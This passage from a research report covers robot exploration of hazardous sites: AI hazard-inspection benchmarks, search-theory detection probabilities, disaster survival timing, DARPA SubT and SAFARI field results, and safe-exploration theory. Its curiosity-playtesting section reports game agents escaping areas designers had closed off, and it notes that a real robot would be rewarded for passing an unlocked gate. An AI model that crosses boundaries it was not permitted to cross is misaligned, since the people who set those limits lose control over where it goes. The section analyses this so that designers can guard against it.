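- It also ignores hazards the robot didn't see. Smoke that hides a hazard can make a bad choice count as good.
- The models can fall back on room names, which require much less visual detail than a search for hazards.
- The test may have missed a real decline. In normal conditions, the models beat a random choice by 9 points (open-weight) and 16 points (closed) from the same starts. The estimated drops of 9 and 10 points would remove all of the first lead and most of the second, but results from 16 buildings vary too much to confirm them.

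The simulation is also lenient because it lets the robot move to an object that the smoke hides completely, as long as the object fills enough pixels and the model guesses that it is there.

### Inspecting a home for hazards

EMRD treats hazards as one consideration in a final choice. Yao, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *HomeSafeBench*, made finding them the whole task. A model controls a simulated robot in one room and has 20 steps to walk, turn, look up or down, and report hazards. It doesn't know how many there are. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks with a total of 3,000 hazards of five types:

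- fire, such as a pillow on a stove
- electric shock, such as a microwave in a sink
- falling objects, such as a coffee pot near the edge of a refrigerator's top
- tripping, such as a bowl in a walkway
- danger to children, such as a knife on a coffee table

A report counts only if it gives the right type of hazard and the right objects. Precision $P$ is the share of reports that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of hazards that the model found. The F1 score combines them:

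$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Inspector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 41.4% | 29.9% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 31.2% | 30.8% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 58.9% | 17.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 47.2% | 11.6% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after training | 58.3% | 37.1% | 45.3% |

The human score comes from one person who did 50 of the tasks. Still, unclear images can't explain a gap this large, since the researchers had already discarded four fifths of the candidate hazards because they weren't clearly visible or convincing.

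The models did best at finding trip hazards and missed most of the others. GPT-5.5 found 57% of the trip hazards but only 9% of the fire hazards. Yao and colleagues conclude that models report too few hazards, since precision usually exceeds recall. GPT-5.5 is an exception, because more than two thirds of its reports were wrong.

The researchers attribute the models' failures mainly to not recognising the hazards they saw, but the results also point to poor exploration. GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot and hardly walked. When the researchers stopped it from walking at all, its F1 score fell by only 2.4 points. With a single fixed view, its F1 score was still 23.0%, three quarters of its normal result. Separating the two causes would require giving the models images from a competent inspector's route, as Zhang and colleagues did in *Theory of Space*.

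Training helped with both. Yao and colleagues generated routes past known hazards and found the first image on each route in which a hazard was noticeable. They then added written reasoning to the routes. Before that image, the reasoning describes a general search of the room, and from that image on, it describes approaching and checking something suspicious. This keeps the model from learning to act on information it wouldn't have in a new room.

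After training on 3,158 such routes, the small Qwen3-VL-4B model walked more and overtook every larger model in the test. Its score fell by 16.1 points when it couldn't walk, so walking was helping it. The training rooms and objects were different from those in the test, but the simulator and the five types of hazard were the same. The trained model still missed 63% of the hazards.

The benchmark's 1,000 tasks all take place in four rooms of one simulated home, which limits their variety. The results also don't include Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 models, so they provide little evidence of how well the best current models inspect buildings for hazards.

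### Hazards that spread

In EMRD and HomeSafeBench, nothing changes unless the robot changes it. But in *HAZARD Challenge* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), fire spreads, water rises or wind blows things away while an agent tries to rescue valuable objects. Each type of disaster has 100 scenes, a quarter of them for testing.

In the fire scenes, each object's temperature $T$ moves towards that of its surroundings at every time step:

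$$T_{\text{new}} = (1-k)\,T + k\,T_{\text{surroundings}}$$

The surrounding temperature is a weighted average of the temperatures of the room and other objects, with more weight on nearby objects. If $k$ were 0.1, an object at 40 °C in surroundings at 200 °C would reach 56 °C after one step and about 70 °C after two. An object catches fire at its ignition point and then loses half its value. In the flood scenes, objects that aren't waterproof lose half their value once they are under water.

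The table shows how much of the objects' total value each agent rescued when it had to recognise them from camera images.

| Agent | Fire | Flood | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.7% | 38.2% | 33.9% |
| Search program that simulates possible plans | 59.2% | 30.6% | 18.0% |
| Agent trained by trial and error | 45.8% | 33.1% | 8.5% |
| Random choice of useful actions | 41.3% | 26.7% | 5.0% |

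Even with GPT-4, 51% of the objects rescued from the floods were already damaged. In one wind scene, the language model sent the agent after the nearest target, a backpack, which the wind carried away faster than the agent could follow.

These models date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. They also worked from text descriptions that included distances and temperatures, and they only had to choose one action, which made the agent look around, to explore. The scores therefore measure decisions under changing conditions more than exploration. Researchers still use the fire and flood scenes, for example in *Multi-scale Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Evolving Environments* (2026).

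One of the researchers' examples involves an out-of-date observation, a problem that static tests can't reveal. GPT-4 chose a distant, more valuable bag at 50 °C over a nearby apple at 71 °C. Zhou and colleagues call this the optimal choice, but the bag's temperature had been rising when it was last recorded, at least 139 steps earlier, so the bag may have been much hotter by then.

In a static building, an old reading remains correct, doorways stay open, and smoke doesn't thicken while the model produces an answer. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that in a real emergency hazards spread and exits become blocked. Their simulation also leaves out people, as they acknowledge, even though the robot's first task is to check that nobody is left inside.

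HAZARD simulates how hazards spread, but by default they don't harm the agent, which can walk through fire. Most of the programs tested did only slightly worse in a harder version where water and wind slow the agent down. The researchers also built a version in which the agent has to stay away from the flames, but they reported no scores for it because the agents could hardly complete the task.

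## What do missed areas and lost time cost at hazardous sites?

If a robot misses a room with an injured person in it, that person may die. Missing an empty room harms no one but gives the same coverage score, because the score records only how much the robot saw. To estimate the harm from a missed area, a rescuer also needs to know how likely it is that someone is there and how likely the robot is to notice them.

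Search theory deals with both probabilities. It began in the US Navy during the Second World War as a way to find enemy submarines, according to *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026). The US Coast Guard applied it to civilian rescue in the 1950s, as *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory* recounts.

### The chance of finding what is there

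The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) splits a search's chance of success into two parts. The probability of containment (POC) is the chance that the target is in the search area. The probability of detection (POD) is the chance that the searcher finds the target if it is there. The probability of success is their product:

$$\text{POS} = \text{POC} \times \text{POD}$$

If there is a 30% chance that someone is inside a building, and the robot has a 60% chance of finding a person who is there, it has an 18% chance of finding someone.

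The best-known formula for POD comes from the mathematician B. O. Koopman. Suppose a robot travels a distance $L$ along a random path through an area $A$, and notices everything within a strip of width $W$ centred on its path. Divide the path into $n$ short pieces. Each piece sweeps an area of $WL/n$, so the chance that it misses the target is $1 - WL/(nA)$. The robot fails only if every piece misses, which gives

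$$\text{POD} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{WL}{nA}\right)^n \approx 1 - e^{-C}, \qquad C = \frac{WL}{A}$$

$C$ is the area swept divided by the total area. Search theorists also call this coverage, but unlike the coverage scores described earlier, it counts repeat sweeps of the same area, so it can exceed 1.

Suppose a robot searches a building with 100 square metres of floor and notices people up to one metre away on either side, so $W$ is 2 metres. After 50 metres of random driving, $C$ is 1 and POD is 63%. Another 50 metres raises POD to 86%, and another 50 to 95%. Each stretch adds less than the one before because more of it covers floor the robot has already searched.

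A robot that follows parallel tracks avoids much of this waste. The table compares random search with two kinds of parallel search. In one, the sensor detects everything within its range and nothing beyond it. The other uses the inverse cube model, a traditional model of how well people in an aircraft spot objects below.

| Search | POD at C = 1 | POD at C = 2 | C needed for a POD of 79% |
|---|---|---|---|
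| Parallel tracks, perfect sensor | 100% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Parallel tracks, inverse cube model | 79% | 99% | 1.00 |
| Random path | 63% | 86% | 1.56 |

The inverse cube model is a rough guide at best because, according to the Coast Guard's paper, nobody had ever confirmed it. Random search is meant as a lower limit on how well an organised search performs, but a search can do even worse if the target moves. If a person walks from an unsearched room into one that the robot has just left, the robot may cover every room without seeing them.

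### What is "nothing found" worth?

If 100 buildings each have a 30% chance of containing one person, then on average 30 of them contain someone. A robot with a POD of 60% finds 18 of these people and misses 12. It reports "nothing found" in those 12 buildings and in the 70 empty ones, so 12 of the 82, or 15%, still have someone inside. With a POD of 90%, it misses 3 people, and that share falls to 3 in 73, or 4%.

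In general, if $p$ is the chance before the search that someone is inside, and $d$ is the POD for the whole building, the chance after an empty search is

$$P(\text{inside} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

| POD | Chance before: 5% | Chance before: 30% | Chance before: 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 15% | 48% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 4% | 19% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.4% | 2% |

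The same search can therefore justify an all-clear in one building but not in another. If a neighbour saw someone go in and nobody saw them leave, even a search with a POD of 90% that finds no one leaves a considerable chance that the person is still inside.

Incomplete exploration makes an all-clear much less reliable. In the simulated evacuations, the open-weight models with a notepad entered 52% of the rooms on average. Even if a robot with that coverage noticed everyone in the rooms it entered, and people were equally likely to be in any room, finding no one would only lower the chance that someone was inside from, say, 30% to 17%.

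The Coast Guard's method of updating the probability after a search leaves out the division in the formula above. In its example, an area has a POC of 60%, a search with a POD of 75% finds nothing, and the new POC is 60% × 25% = 15%. This is useful for adding up the results of several searches, because what is left of the original 100% is the chance that they have all failed. But the chance that the target is still in the area is 15/55, or 27%, because the search had a 55% chance of finding nothing.

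A second search helps most if it can find what the first one missed. With two independent searches, the combined POD is

$$\text{POD}_{\text{both}} = 1 - (1-\text{POD}_1)(1-\text{POD}_2)$$

Two independent searches, each with a 60% probability of detection (POD), have a combined POD of 84%. But if the first robot missed people because they were behind a locked door, an identical robot will miss them too, and the combined POD stays at 60%. Sending a different sensor, or a person with a key, may find more people than repeating the same search.

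### When people are in the hardest places to reach

Area coverage equals POD only if the target is equally likely to be anywhere and the robot notices everything it covers. Suppose the robot searches 90 of the 100 square metres perfectly but can't enter a 10-square-metre storeroom because debris blocks the door. If people are equally likely to be anywhere, POD is 90%, and the chance that someone is still inside after the search finds no one is 4%. If a person in the building has a 50% chance of being in the storeroom, POD falls to 50% and the chance that someone is still inside rises to 18%.

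In the second case, a robot that searched only the storeroom would achieve the same POD with 10% coverage. A search plan should therefore consider where people are likely to be and how long each place takes to search, as well as how much floor the robot can cover.

In *Study on Search and Rescue Operations in the 1995 Hanshin-Awaji Earthquake*, Murakami, Takemoto and Sakamoto analysed about 1,900 fire department rescue operations after the earthquake in Kobe, Japan. People trapped in collapsed concrete or steel buildings tended to survive longer than those in wooden ones, probably because beams and floors left gaps between them. But rescue operations in these buildings also took much longer. Among the 549 operations with complete records, those in concrete or steel buildings averaged 200 minutes, compared with 115 minutes in detached wooden houses.

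So as time passes, a growing share of the people who can still be saved may be in the buildings that need the most work. A robot that maximises area per minute would tend to leave those buildings until last. The Kobe times include digging people out and exclude searches that found nobody, so they don't show how long it takes to search a concrete building.

Helpers who arrive earlier can have a similar effect. Murakami and colleagues estimate that neighbours, families and friends carried out about 67% of the rescues in Kobe, or 45% if only half of the injured had been trapped. If these helpers first rescue the people who are easiest to reach, those still trapped when a robot arrives will mostly be in places that are hard to reach.

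Search planners can give likely places more weight, but their probabilities are estimates. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* distinguishes the true probability of detection (POD) from the one a planner calculates using an assumed probability map. The paper proves that merging several maps before planning can lead to a lower true POD than combining plans based on the separate maps. It also proves that the true POD of an optimal plan approaches 100% as search time grows without limit, but a team with one hour can't rely on that result. The Coast Guard advises searchers to consider whether they are looking in the wrong place if the calculated chance of success is high but they have found nothing.

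### How much is an hour worth?

After a building collapse, most survivors get out early. In earthquakes in China, Italy and Armenia, rescuers pulled out 85% to 95% of the surviving trapped casualties within 24 hours, according to *Major Earthquakes of the Past Decade (2000-2010)*. *The Human Impact of Earthquakes* reports that 84% of the survivors of the 1990 earthquake in the Philippines were rescued within the first hour.

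These figures don't show how quickly trapped people die, because rescuers reach the easiest cases first, and many of those people might have survived a longer wait. The effect of delay also varies between disasters. *Mortality in the L'Aquila (Central Italy) Earthquake of 6 April 2009* concludes that long entrapment was not a major cause of death there.

Hospital records can understate the effect of delay because they leave out people who die before they arrive. *Golden Hours in Disaster Response and Early Clinical Outcomes* (Yeşil and Yaman, 2026) studied 63 patients who reached a Turkish hospital within a day of the February 2023 earthquakes. Those who arrived after more than six hours had worse muscle damage. The researchers found no link between arrival time and death, but only three of the 63 died. The study excluded seven other patients who had been under rubble and died before doctors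 could complete their tests. All seven had arrived at least 6.5 hours after the earthquake.

A simple model shows when speed matters more than completeness. Suppose one robot covers 60% of a site in two hours and can't reach the rest, while a slower robot covers the whole site in ten hours. Both work at a constant rate and notice everyone in the places they cover, people are equally likely to be anywhere, and rescue follows immediately. If the number of trapped people still alive halves every $h$ hours, a robot that covers a share $c$ of the site in $T$ hours finds this share of them alive:

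$$\text{found alive} = \frac{c}{T}\int_0^T 2^{-t/h}\,dt$$

| Number alive halves every | Fast robot, 60% in 2 hours | Slow robot, 100% in 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 43% | 28% |
| 4 hours | 51% | 48% |
| 6 hours | 54% | 59% |
| 24 hours | 58% | 87% |

The fast robot saves more people if the number of people still alive halves in less than about four and a half hours, and otherwise the slow robot saves more.

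A rescue team with both robots can send the fast one first and then search the remaining 40% more slowly. Even if that part takes another eight hours, the combined search has covered more area than the slow robot alone at every moment until both finish. This order works only if the fast robot notices the people in the places it marks as covered, because the team may not look there again.

Speed matters less if nobody is in immediate danger. A company that wants to reopen a chemical plant loses money while a robot searches for leaks, but it needs a reliable all-clear before it sends workers back in.

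Avalanche data suggest that faster rescue improves survival. *Avalanche Survival Rates in Switzerland, 1981-2020* reports a median rescue time of 10 minutes for companions and 90 minutes for organised teams, and that people rescued by companions were 2.9 times as likely to survive. Organised teams may get more of the difficult cases, so the delay may not explain the whole difference in survival.

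A search can also go on too long. *Surviving Collapsed Structure Entrapment after Earthquakes* (2012) warns that rescuers usually keep searching for many days after the last person comes out alive, which can divert help from other survivors. But stopping early is also risky. *Earthquake victims in focus* describes a patient who survived 222 hours under rubble in Türkiye, and it recommends searching for at least ten days. If a robot's POD is known, rescuers could use it to estimate how likely they are to have missed someone, which could help them decide when to stop.

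### The Subterranean Challenge

The Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, scored robot teams on what they found within a time limit. Its final took place in September 2021 in a Kentucky cavern, on a course that combined tunnels, urban spaces and caves.

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes rules that gave each team 60 minutes to find 40 artefacts, such as backpacks, phones, a gas source and mannequins representing survivors. A report earned one point if it named the right type of artefact and gave a position within 5 metres of the true one. Teams could submit only 45 reports, so each wrong guess left them with fewer attempts.

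The organisers also recorded coverage, map quality and distance travelled, but *NeBula* (2021), a paper by one of the competing teams, describes these as interim measures. A team got no points for exploring a tunnel unless it also found and located the artefacts there.

The two best teams, CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61, each scored 23 points, so even they missed 17 of the 40 artefacts. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that the other six teams scored 18, 17, 13, 7, 2 and 2. CERBERUS won the $2 million prize on a tie-break because it scored its last point with more than a minute left, while CSIRO Data61 scored its last with less than 30 seconds left.

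An artefact found in the first minute counted as much as one found in the last, except in the tie-break, though finding it sooner would have mattered if it had been an injured person.

Team MARBLE, which came third, explored roughly half of the course and found 18 artefacts, according to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023). If the artefacts were spread evenly, about 20 were in the half it explored, so most of those it missed were in areas it never reached. Better coverage would probably have helped this team more than better recognition.

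*An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) describes other robots, from team CoSTAR, that explored successfully but recorded no artefacts. The team found 55% of the artefacts in a 30-minute preliminary run but only 13 of 40 (32.5%) in the final.

People played a large part in these results. CSIRO Data61's team set its detectors to miss as little as possible, which produced many false alarms, and an operator checked every detection before submitting it. Robinson and colleagues later compared robots with and without an operator in 16 real missions based on the competition. With an operator, the robots found more artefacts, covered more new ground and went longer between safety-related events. In routine conditions, scores were similar with and without an operator. Operators stepped in to send robots to promising areas or guide them through places where the robots often made mistakes.

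### SAFARI: high coverage, missed objects

Robots in more recent field tests need less help, but they still miss objects in areas they have covered. In *SAFARI*, Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged robot with a depth camera search three outdoor sites for objects they had placed there: litter along a road, hazard plates near storage tanks, and targets from the categories "human", "bag" and "backpack" near a partially collapsed building. The robot had the boundary of each site but no map of the interior.

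SAFARI's map separates places that appear free of hazards from places the robot hasn't examined well enough. The robot chooses its next destination from the frontiers between well-observed ground and the rest. Here, coverage is the share of accessible ground that the robot has observed well enough, so a glance from far away may not count.

The researchers ran 11 missions with different settings. The table shows the one mission at each site that used the standard settings.

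| | Roadside | Storage tanks | Collapsed building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible ground | 275 of 317 m² | 193 of 278 m² | 97 of 198 m² |
| Time to 50% coverage | 41 s | 83 s | 32 s |
| Time to 75% coverage | 107 s | 110 s | 58 s |
| Time to 90% coverage | 235 s | 243 s | 86 s |
| End of mission | 744 s | 425 s | 221 s |
| Final coverage | 99.9% | 93.4% | 100% |
| Objects found | 8 of 8 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 |

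On the road, the robot gained 23 percentage points of coverage per minute until it reached 90%, then only about 1 point per minute. In 8 of the 11 missions, it spent more time exploring after reaching 90% than before. Two of the three exceptions were at the storage tanks, where the robot never got beyond 95%.

The robot finished slowly partly because its standard setting sent it to the most informative frontier regardless of distance, which left small gaps all over the site. When set to prefer nearby frontiers, it finished the road in 471 seconds instead of 744, but it found only 6 of the 8 objects. At the other sites, the same change didn't save time at every stage.

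Across all 11 missions, average coverage was 98.7%, but the robot found only 52 of the 70 objects, or 74%. If there is a 30% chance that an object is in an area, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance to 10% when the probability of detection (POD) is 74%. Mistaking coverage for POD would give about 0.6%.

The coverage score for the collapsed building also leaves out about half of the site, because the robot couldn't walk there. Someone could be trapped under the rubble in that half. On the ground it could reach, the robot found only 6 of 12 objects over three missions, although it reached 100% coverage each time. The researchers attribute the misses to low contrast between the objects and their background. In the mission with standard settings, the robot also mistook rubble for a person.

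These misses affect whether the last 10% of coverage is worth the time. Suppose a robot has covered 90% of a site and notices 80% of the objects in the area it covers, so its POD is 72%. Covering the remaining 10% would raise its POD to 80%. Taking a second, independent look at the first 90% would let it notice 96% of the objects there, raising its POD to 86%. On the road, the first 90% took less than half as long as the last 10%, so the second look could be faster and more effective. However, the calculation assumes that the second look is independent, and a transparent bottle may be just as hard to see the next time. It also assumes that objects aren't especially likely to be in the last 10%.

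One pair of missions shows how faster coverage can mean fewer detections. SAFARI counts an empty view as evidence that nothing is there only if the camera could have seen an object of the expected size at that distance. An object with radius $R$ at distance $r$ appears about $2fR/r$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With an expected radius of 20 cm, an empty view counts fully up to 3.6 metres away and less beyond that, while a radius of 1.2 metres extends full weight to the camera's limit of 6 metres.

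With the larger setting, the robot covered the road in 23% less time and walked 21% less. Final coverage was 99.9% at both settings, but the robot found only 4 of the 8 objects at the larger setting, compared with all 8 at the smaller one. It found the large rubbish bins but missed some of the small litter. Each setting was tested in only one mission, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A plausible cause is that the detector had trouble recognising small objects from a distance. It rarely recognised bottles from more than 3.5 metres away, but it recognised the bins in over 90% of images at up to 6 metres.

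The robot operated on its own for 97.6% of the time, and 8 of the 11 missions had no intervention. Operators intervened 11 times in the other three, sometimes to stop the robot from walking towards an obstacle and sometimes because errors in its map had trapped it behind obstacles that didn't exist. In one mission, an operator hurried it through the last area because it was overheating and its battery was low. Heat and battery life limited missions to about 30 minutes, so a slow, thorough search of a much larger site would require several robots or breaks to recharge.

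Autonomy and coverage don't make up for an unknown probability of detection (POD). SAFARI's detector gives a confidence score for each object it recognises, but not the rate at which it misses objects that are there. Kafkasyali and colleagues want future detectors to provide this rate. Until then, field tests can give only a rough estimate. The search of the collapsed building found 6 of 12 objects, so the true POD could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 79%, even if the 12 results were independent. With a POD in that range, an empty search of the accessible ground would lower a 30% chance that someone is there to somewhere between 8% and 25%.

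## Can exploring itself cause harm?

An exploring robot can fall down a stairwell, knock over a gas cylinder or drive into a person, and some accidents are irreversible. An unfamiliar place may hold useful information, but it may also be dangerous. A curiosity reward measures only surprise, so it doesn't distinguish useful information from danger, and it may even favour accidents because they are often hard to predict.

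### A robot at a stairwell

Suppose a robot is on a landing between a corridor and an open stairwell. It has seen corridors before but never a stairwell, so its prediction error is higher at the stairwell. If it drives to the edge to look down, it has a 5% chance of falling.

| Choice | Curiosity reward | Chance of a fall | Reward minus 10 × chance of a fall | If the limit is a 1% chance of a fall |
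|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 | Allowed |
| Stairwell edge | 0.8 | 5% | 0.3 | Forbidden |

With curiosity alone, the robot goes to the edge. If the designers add a penalty of 10 for a fall, it chooses the corridor at first. The corridor's reward shrinks as the robot explores it, and once that reward drops below 0.3, the edge becomes the better choice again. The edge is worth less than standing still only if the penalty exceeds 16. A hard limit on the chance of a fall keeps the robot away from the edge however familiar the corridor becomes, but it may also leave the stairs unexplored.

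Both remedies depend on knowing the chance of a fall. If the robot's model has a high prediction error in the stairwell, its estimate of the danger may be poor too. An occupancy map that marks every low surface as free could make the problem worse, because stairs going down could look like open floor.

A fall down the stairs usually ends the run, which gives an agent that counts later rewards some reason to be careful. If it expects to earn another 10 units of reward, a 5% chance of falling lowers that expected reward by 0.5. But curiosity rewards shrink as the building becomes familiar, so the agent has less to lose, and its lost rewards don't include harm to anyone it hits when it falls.

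### Curious agents in closed areas

Researchers at the video game company Electronic Arts used this kind of behaviour to find faults in a game. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 320 agents on a map measuring 500 by 500 metres, with walls to climb, gaps to jump and lifts to ride. The reward depended on visit counts, not on prediction error:

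$$R = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{N}{500}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of visits to the nearest recorded point, and these points are at least 5 metres apart. The reward is about 0.5 at a new point, 0.25 at a point with 250 visits, and zero at a point with 500. Once the agents have used up the rewards in the open areas, they can earn more only in places they have rarely visited, including places behind a barrier.

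The agents covered 90% of the map in about 24 hours, and they also got into areas the designers had meant to close off. Some left the map through a wall segment the researchers had deliberately made passable. Others used unintended faults. At one corner, the slope of the walls let them climb to a platform they should have reached only by lift. In an early version of the map, agents got stuck between two objects until the game's physics engine threw them into the air and out of the map. Leaving the map ended the run, but the reward included no penalty for it.

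Rewarding an agent for reaching new places can help game testers find unintended ways into closed areas. In a real building, a robot with the same reward would get as much for going through a gate that someone forgot to lock as for entering any other new place. A reward for prediction error could also lead a robot into closed areas. To keep it out, designers need a penalty or constraint that covers those areas, or a barrier that holds even when a robot tries many ways around it.

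### Why a limit on average cost isn't enough

A constrained decision process keeps reward and cost separate, so the designers don't have to decide how much curiosity a fall is worth. The agent maximises its expected reward while its expected cost stays within a budget $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward and $c_t$ the cost at step $t$. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that standard methods such as linear programming solve this problem efficiently. The solution is only as good as the agent's estimates of the effects and costs of its actions.

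The budget applies to the average over many runs, so a robot can stay within it and still cause a catastrophe in a single run. Suppose the budget is 1 unit of damage per run. A robot that scrapes a wall once in every run, causing 1 unit of damage each time, stays within the budget. So does a robot that usually causes no damage but has a 1 in 1,000 chance per run of knocking over a gas cylinder, causing 1,000 units. If its runs are independent, the second robot has a 63% chance of causing at least one such accident in 1,000 runs.

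Designers can assign the accident a cost of a million, which lowers the permitted rate to one in a million runs. But the agent then has to estimate the probability of an event it may never have observed. If the true risk is one in a thousand and the agent estimates it at one in a million, the agent will exceed the budget while calculating that it is within it.

### Exploring only where the robot can come back

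Many exploration methods assume that an agent can get from any state to any other. Researchers call such an environment ergodic. In an ergodic environment, no mistake is permanent. But a helicopter that has crashed can't take off again, so Moldovan and Abbeel require the robot to preserve a way back. If someone recalls the robot at time $T$, its chance of getting home must be at least $\delta$:

$$\Pr\big(\text{return to } s_0 \mid \text{explore with } \pi_o \text{ until } T,\ \text{then follow } \pi_r\big) \ge \delta$$

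Here $s_0$ is the home state, $\pi_o$ is the exploration policy, and $\pi_r$ is the return policy. The probability includes the robot's uncertainty about the environment, which makes the condition stricter than it may seem.

For example, suppose a robot can drop from a ledge into a room with two exits. One leads home and the other into a shaft, but the robot can't tell which is which. A way back exists, but the robot has only a 50% chance of taking it.

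Averaging over the possibilities can also hide a danger. Suppose a door closes behind the robot and is equally likely to be permanently locked or never locked. In an averaged model, each attempt to open it succeeds half the time, so the robot appears certain to get out if it keeps trying. The robot actually has a 50% chance of being trapped permanently.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets their condition is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in all cases. Their program therefore uses a stricter condition that is easier to calculate. The program subtracts a penalty for uncertain moves to get a lower limit on the chance of return, then looks for the best exploration policy that keeps this limit above $\delta$. Because the condition is stricter, the program may reject safe routes. In one example, it overestimated the risk by a factor of two.

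The researchers tested the method with a simulated rover on a 2 by 1 km map of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about terrain heights in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
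|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

Without the constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. When it had to keep a 98% chance of not getting stuck, it learned more than twice as much, because it remained free to move. Lowering the requirement to 70% let it explore far more, but with a greater risk of getting stuck. At 100%, it couldn't explore at all. The results come from one area of terrain, so they don't show which setting would be best elsewhere.

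The 98% applies to each plan, not to the whole mission. The program makes a new plan after every step and treats the rover's current position as the new home, so each plan can carry its own risk. A robot that took 50 independent risks of 2% each would have only a 36% chance of getting through all of them safely.

Being able to return home also doesn't guarantee that a robot travels safely. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore combines three requirements: a place must itself be safe, the robot must be able to reach it through safe places only, and it must be able to return through safe places only. Even this protects other people only if the definition of "safe" includes them, since a robot that has knocked over a gas cylinder can still return home.

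The robot needs some way to learn about a danger before reaching it. Moldovan and Abbeel consider this critical for safety, and their rover measures the height of both nearby and distant ground. In the stairwell example, a camera tilted towards the floor might show the drop from two metres away, so the robot could record the stairs without going to the edge.

### Must a thorough explorer destroy itself?

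Some guarantees of good performance force an agent to keep taking risks. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove this for agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that they eventually do as well as possible in any environment that a computer could simulate. For every such environment $\nu$, the following has to hold with probability 1:

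$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before time $t$, $V^{*}$ is the highest expected reward any policy could still achieve from there, and $V^{\pi}$ is the expected reward of the agent's own policy. The comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if no policy could do better from there.

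The proof also relies on the No Heaven Assumption. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and the assumption is that the agent's prospects in the true environment never approach receiving the maximum reward forever. If they did, the agent could safely stop looking for anything better.

The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose the agent has carried out some sequence of actions ten times and never does so again, although it keeps getting the opportunity.
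2. There is another possible environment that behaves identically up to this point, but where the eleventh attempt leads to the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent can't tell the two environments apart without an eleventh attempt. If it never makes one, it misses the maximum reward in the second environment and so isn't asymptotically optimal.
4. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts. The agent therefore has to repeat every sequence endlessly, as long as the opportunity keeps arising.
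5. If one of these sequences destroys the agent with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ each time, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero.

If each attempt carries a 0.1% risk of destruction, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000. It can avoid eventual destruction only if opportunities to destroy itself stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without such opportunities incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world could hardly lose every means of destroying itself without losing much of its ability to act. They conclude that the agent will be either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

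The theorem shows that in a dangerous world, an agent can't be certain both of eventually finding the best policy and of staying safe and capable. It describes what happens over unlimited time, so it doesn't show that a curious robot will destroy itself during a 30-minute mission. It also applies only to agents that are guaranteed to find the best policy eventually. Nobody has proved this very strong guarantee for the curious agents described earlier, whose reward for a familiar danger may fade long before they have tried it thousands of times.

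One reply is to give up the guarantee and let the agent stop exploring when the likely benefit is too small. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions, one of which always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this moment never comes. At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.59 on average, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes 99% sure that the moment will never come. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying.

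This agent may miss a permanent reward of 1, and it isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable. But its safety depends on its initial beliefs, because if it starts out believing stairwells are harmless, it may still fall down one.

### Leaving the exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose another approach, an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. At each step, Mentee hands over control with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from the mentor's actions. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward, given what it has learned so far.

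Mentee has a weaker guarantee than an asymptotically optimal agent. In the long run, it gets at least as much reward as the mentor. The probability that it hands control to the mentor falls to zero over time, because the total amount it can learn is finite.

The researchers tested Mentee in a small grid world where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. In 20 simulations, Mentee earned more on average than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

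The method needs a mentor who avoids the dangers, but at an accident site, a remote operator may know no more about the floor ahead than the robot's camera shows. Cohen and colleagues also warn that Mentee is safe only while it is exploring. When it pursues a reward on its own, it may misjudge an unfamiliar situation and enter a trap.

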